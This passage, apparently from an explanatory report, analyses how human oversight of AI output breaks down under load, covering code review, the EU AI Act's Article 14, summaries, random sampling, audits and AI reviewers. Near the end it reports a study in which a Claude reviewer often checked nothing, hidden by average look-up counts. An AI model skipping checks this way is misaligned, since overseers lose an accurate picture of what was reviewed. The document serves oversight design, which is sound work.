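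Bodkin and colleagues found that human review also became less detailed in open-source AI projects, where the code and the reviews are public. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell to 36 per cent of its earlier level for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46 per cent for those without. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without such traces, so counting reviews would have missed most of the change. They reviewed less than 30 per cent of the pull requests from accounts that submit them in bulk with automated tools.

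Individual reviewers also change with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents during seven months of 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1 per cent of it in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 per cent in the second half, and they commented on specific lines about a fifth less often. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period.

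Approvals may have risen because reviewers grew careless or because the agents improved. Yu and colleagues think carelessness is more likely, partly because comments declined most among the reviewers whose approvals rose, but better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The stronger evidence is that approval rose with the number of AI changes a person had already reviewed and hardly at all with the date, whereas steady improvement in the agents should have made it rise with the date. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule out that the reviewers were right to trust the code more.

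*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, and 3.4 times as many agreed as disagreed that keeping up with reviews had been difficult. One developer said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". But respondents did not report a significant change in the avoidable quality problems that code authors leave for reviewers to find.

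### Hiring reviewers or limiting the flow

Hiring more reviewers raises C, but Naito shows why this may not help for long. If V × L grows by a fixed percentage each year and C stays constant, multiplying C by k postpones the moment when the load exceeds capacity by

ln k ÷ ln(1 + g) years

where g is the annual growth rate. With 30 per cent growth, doubling the number of reviewers buys 2.6 years. A permanent 95 per cent cut in the load, from better tools or stricter entry rules, buys 11.4 years. If the load doubles every year, twice as many reviewers buy only one year. The conclusion changes if capacity also grows by a percentage each year and keeps pace with the load, which would probably require AI to do a growing share of the reviewing.

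Naito discusses institutions that can't control how many submissions they receive, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. In December 2025 the Japanese patent office received 82,188 applications, 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito proposes to score each submission by features that anyone can count, such as pages and claims, and to cap the total score admitted for review, so that submissions above the cap wait. In simulations with assumed growth rates, this postponed overload by a median of three years compared with extra review capacity alone. It would also delay good applications along with bad ones, and applicants with money could pay to get around some of the obstacles.

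A company that runs its own agents has an easier option. It can limit how many it starts to keep V at a level its reviewers can manage, though it then gives up some of the output it wanted from them.

### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context (European Commission, *Article 14*, official text as of July 2026).

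The people in charge of the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output in any particular situation, and to stop the system. The system must be provided in a form that helps them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The article's only numerical requirement concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. This at least doubles the staff time per match, but hurried checks could still satisfy the rule. The article contains no bit rate, minimum review time or maximum number of outputs per person, and estimates of human thinking speed don't affect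 whether a developer complies with it.

The inequality could make "effectively" more specific. If one employee oversees a system that ranks 1,000 job applicants in an eight-hour day, the employee has about 29 seconds for each. An inspector could compare that with the time a proper check takes. But Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to check every output, so the employer could reply that the employee monitors the system as a whole and looks closely only at unusual cases. V would then be the number of unusual cases, and the inspector would have to ask who or what selects them.

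Legal scholars have found other gaps. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on developers neglects the design and working conditions that cause over-reliance, and that the duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. An employer who sets a quota of 1,000 applicants a day can make any warning label from the developer ineffective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific rules.

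Overload also makes it unfair to hold the overseer responsible. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. An employee who has 29 seconds to review each applicant is in that position if the company later uses their signature to blame them for a decision.

### Summaries

Summaries reduce L. Reading a 375-word answer takes about 95 seconds at normal speed, while a 30-word disclosure of the kind Kamble proposes takes about eight. A supervisor could therefore read 12 times as many disclosures as full answers in the same time.

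The supervisor now depends on whoever writes the summary. If the system that did the work also describes it, the description will omit any mistake the system didn't notice and anything it conceals. A score is even less informative, because the user can't tell from a low autonomy score which step to check. Summaries work best when people know in advance which facts matter, such as the amount and recipient of a payment, and when a separate program can copy those facts from the records.

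Loosmore expects a good dashboard to convey orders of magnitude more bits per second than prose. The paper offers no measurement to support this, and a detailed display can still omit the fault. Whatever the format, a supervisor has to open the full record sometimes to find out whether the summaries are reliable, preferably for cases chosen at random.

### Sampling

Sampling reduces V. If a share f of all outputs is faulty and a reviewer checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is

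1 − (1 − f)^n

Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to plan audits. The first three rows of the table are theirs, and the last applies the same formula to a rarer fault.

| Share of faulty outputs | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of outputs, so sampling keeps working as that total grows. Sampling is good at revealing that a process has gone wrong in general, but poor at catching a single disastrous output. A reviewer who checks 17 of 10,000 outputs at random has a 0.17 per cent chance of finding a single disastrous one.

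Bodkin and colleagues propose sampling people's understanding instead of the code. In their comprehension audits, independent experts pick a piece of AI research, which may consist of hundreds of parallel agent runs, and question the responsible staff at short notice. The staff have to explain, without help from AI, how it works and why they built it that way. A meeting might last 90 minutes, so 17 audits a quarter would take about 26 hours of meetings, plus preparation. If the staff fail, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until they can show that they understand it.

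Comprehension audits may also make people check AI systems more carefully. In a 1996 experiment, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more carefully. But nobody has tried these audits at an AI company yet, and people who understand a design thoroughly can still miss a flaw in it.

The result of sampling depends on who draws the sample. A company that chooses its own cases can choose easy ones, and staff who know which cases are coming can prepare. Random selection by an outsider prevents both. Auditors who instead choose cases with warning signs can find rare faults sooner, but they depend on those signs being reliable, and their results don't show how common the faults are.

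### Reviewing with AI

An AI reviewer can look at every output and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. Naito objects that a fallible checker needs checking too, and that a person who approves work because the AI reviewer found no problem certifies something nobody has reviewed. The objection is fair when nobody has measured the AI reviewer's error rate, but it is too strict as a general rule, since people routinely rely on imperfect instruments whose error rates they know.

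An organization can measure the share of faults a model reviewer catches by planting known faults in the code and counting how many it finds. The planted faults have to resemble the real ones, which is difficult if the model that wrote the code and the model that reviews it miss the same kinds of fault. People who plant only familiar faults would then overestimate the reviewer.

AI reviewers can also skip work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed AI-written drafts and could check them by looking up lines of a company's financial statement one at a time. The model made more look-ups on average when told that errors were more common. But in almost every review it checked either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two near the error rate at which checking became worthwhile, given the costs stated in the prompt. This all-or-nothing approach wasted little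 time in this task, but an organization that knew only the average number of look-ups would not realize that many drafts had gone through unchecked.

The three methods can support each other. Suppose the developer with 443 pull requests and 20 hours a month uses an AI reviewer that flags a tenth of the pull requests. Careful review of the 44 flagged pull requests takes 13.5 hours. The other 6.5 hours are enough to review 21 of the remaining 399, chosen at random by someone who runs neither the coding agents nor the AI reviewer.

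If the AI reviewer has wrongly cleared 10 per cent of those 399, the random checks have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty change within the month, assuming the developer recognizes a fault when they see it. If it has wrongly cleared 1 per cent, the chance is only 19 per cent. Over a year that chance rises to 92 per cent, but by then the AI reviewer will have cleared nearly 50 faulty changes.
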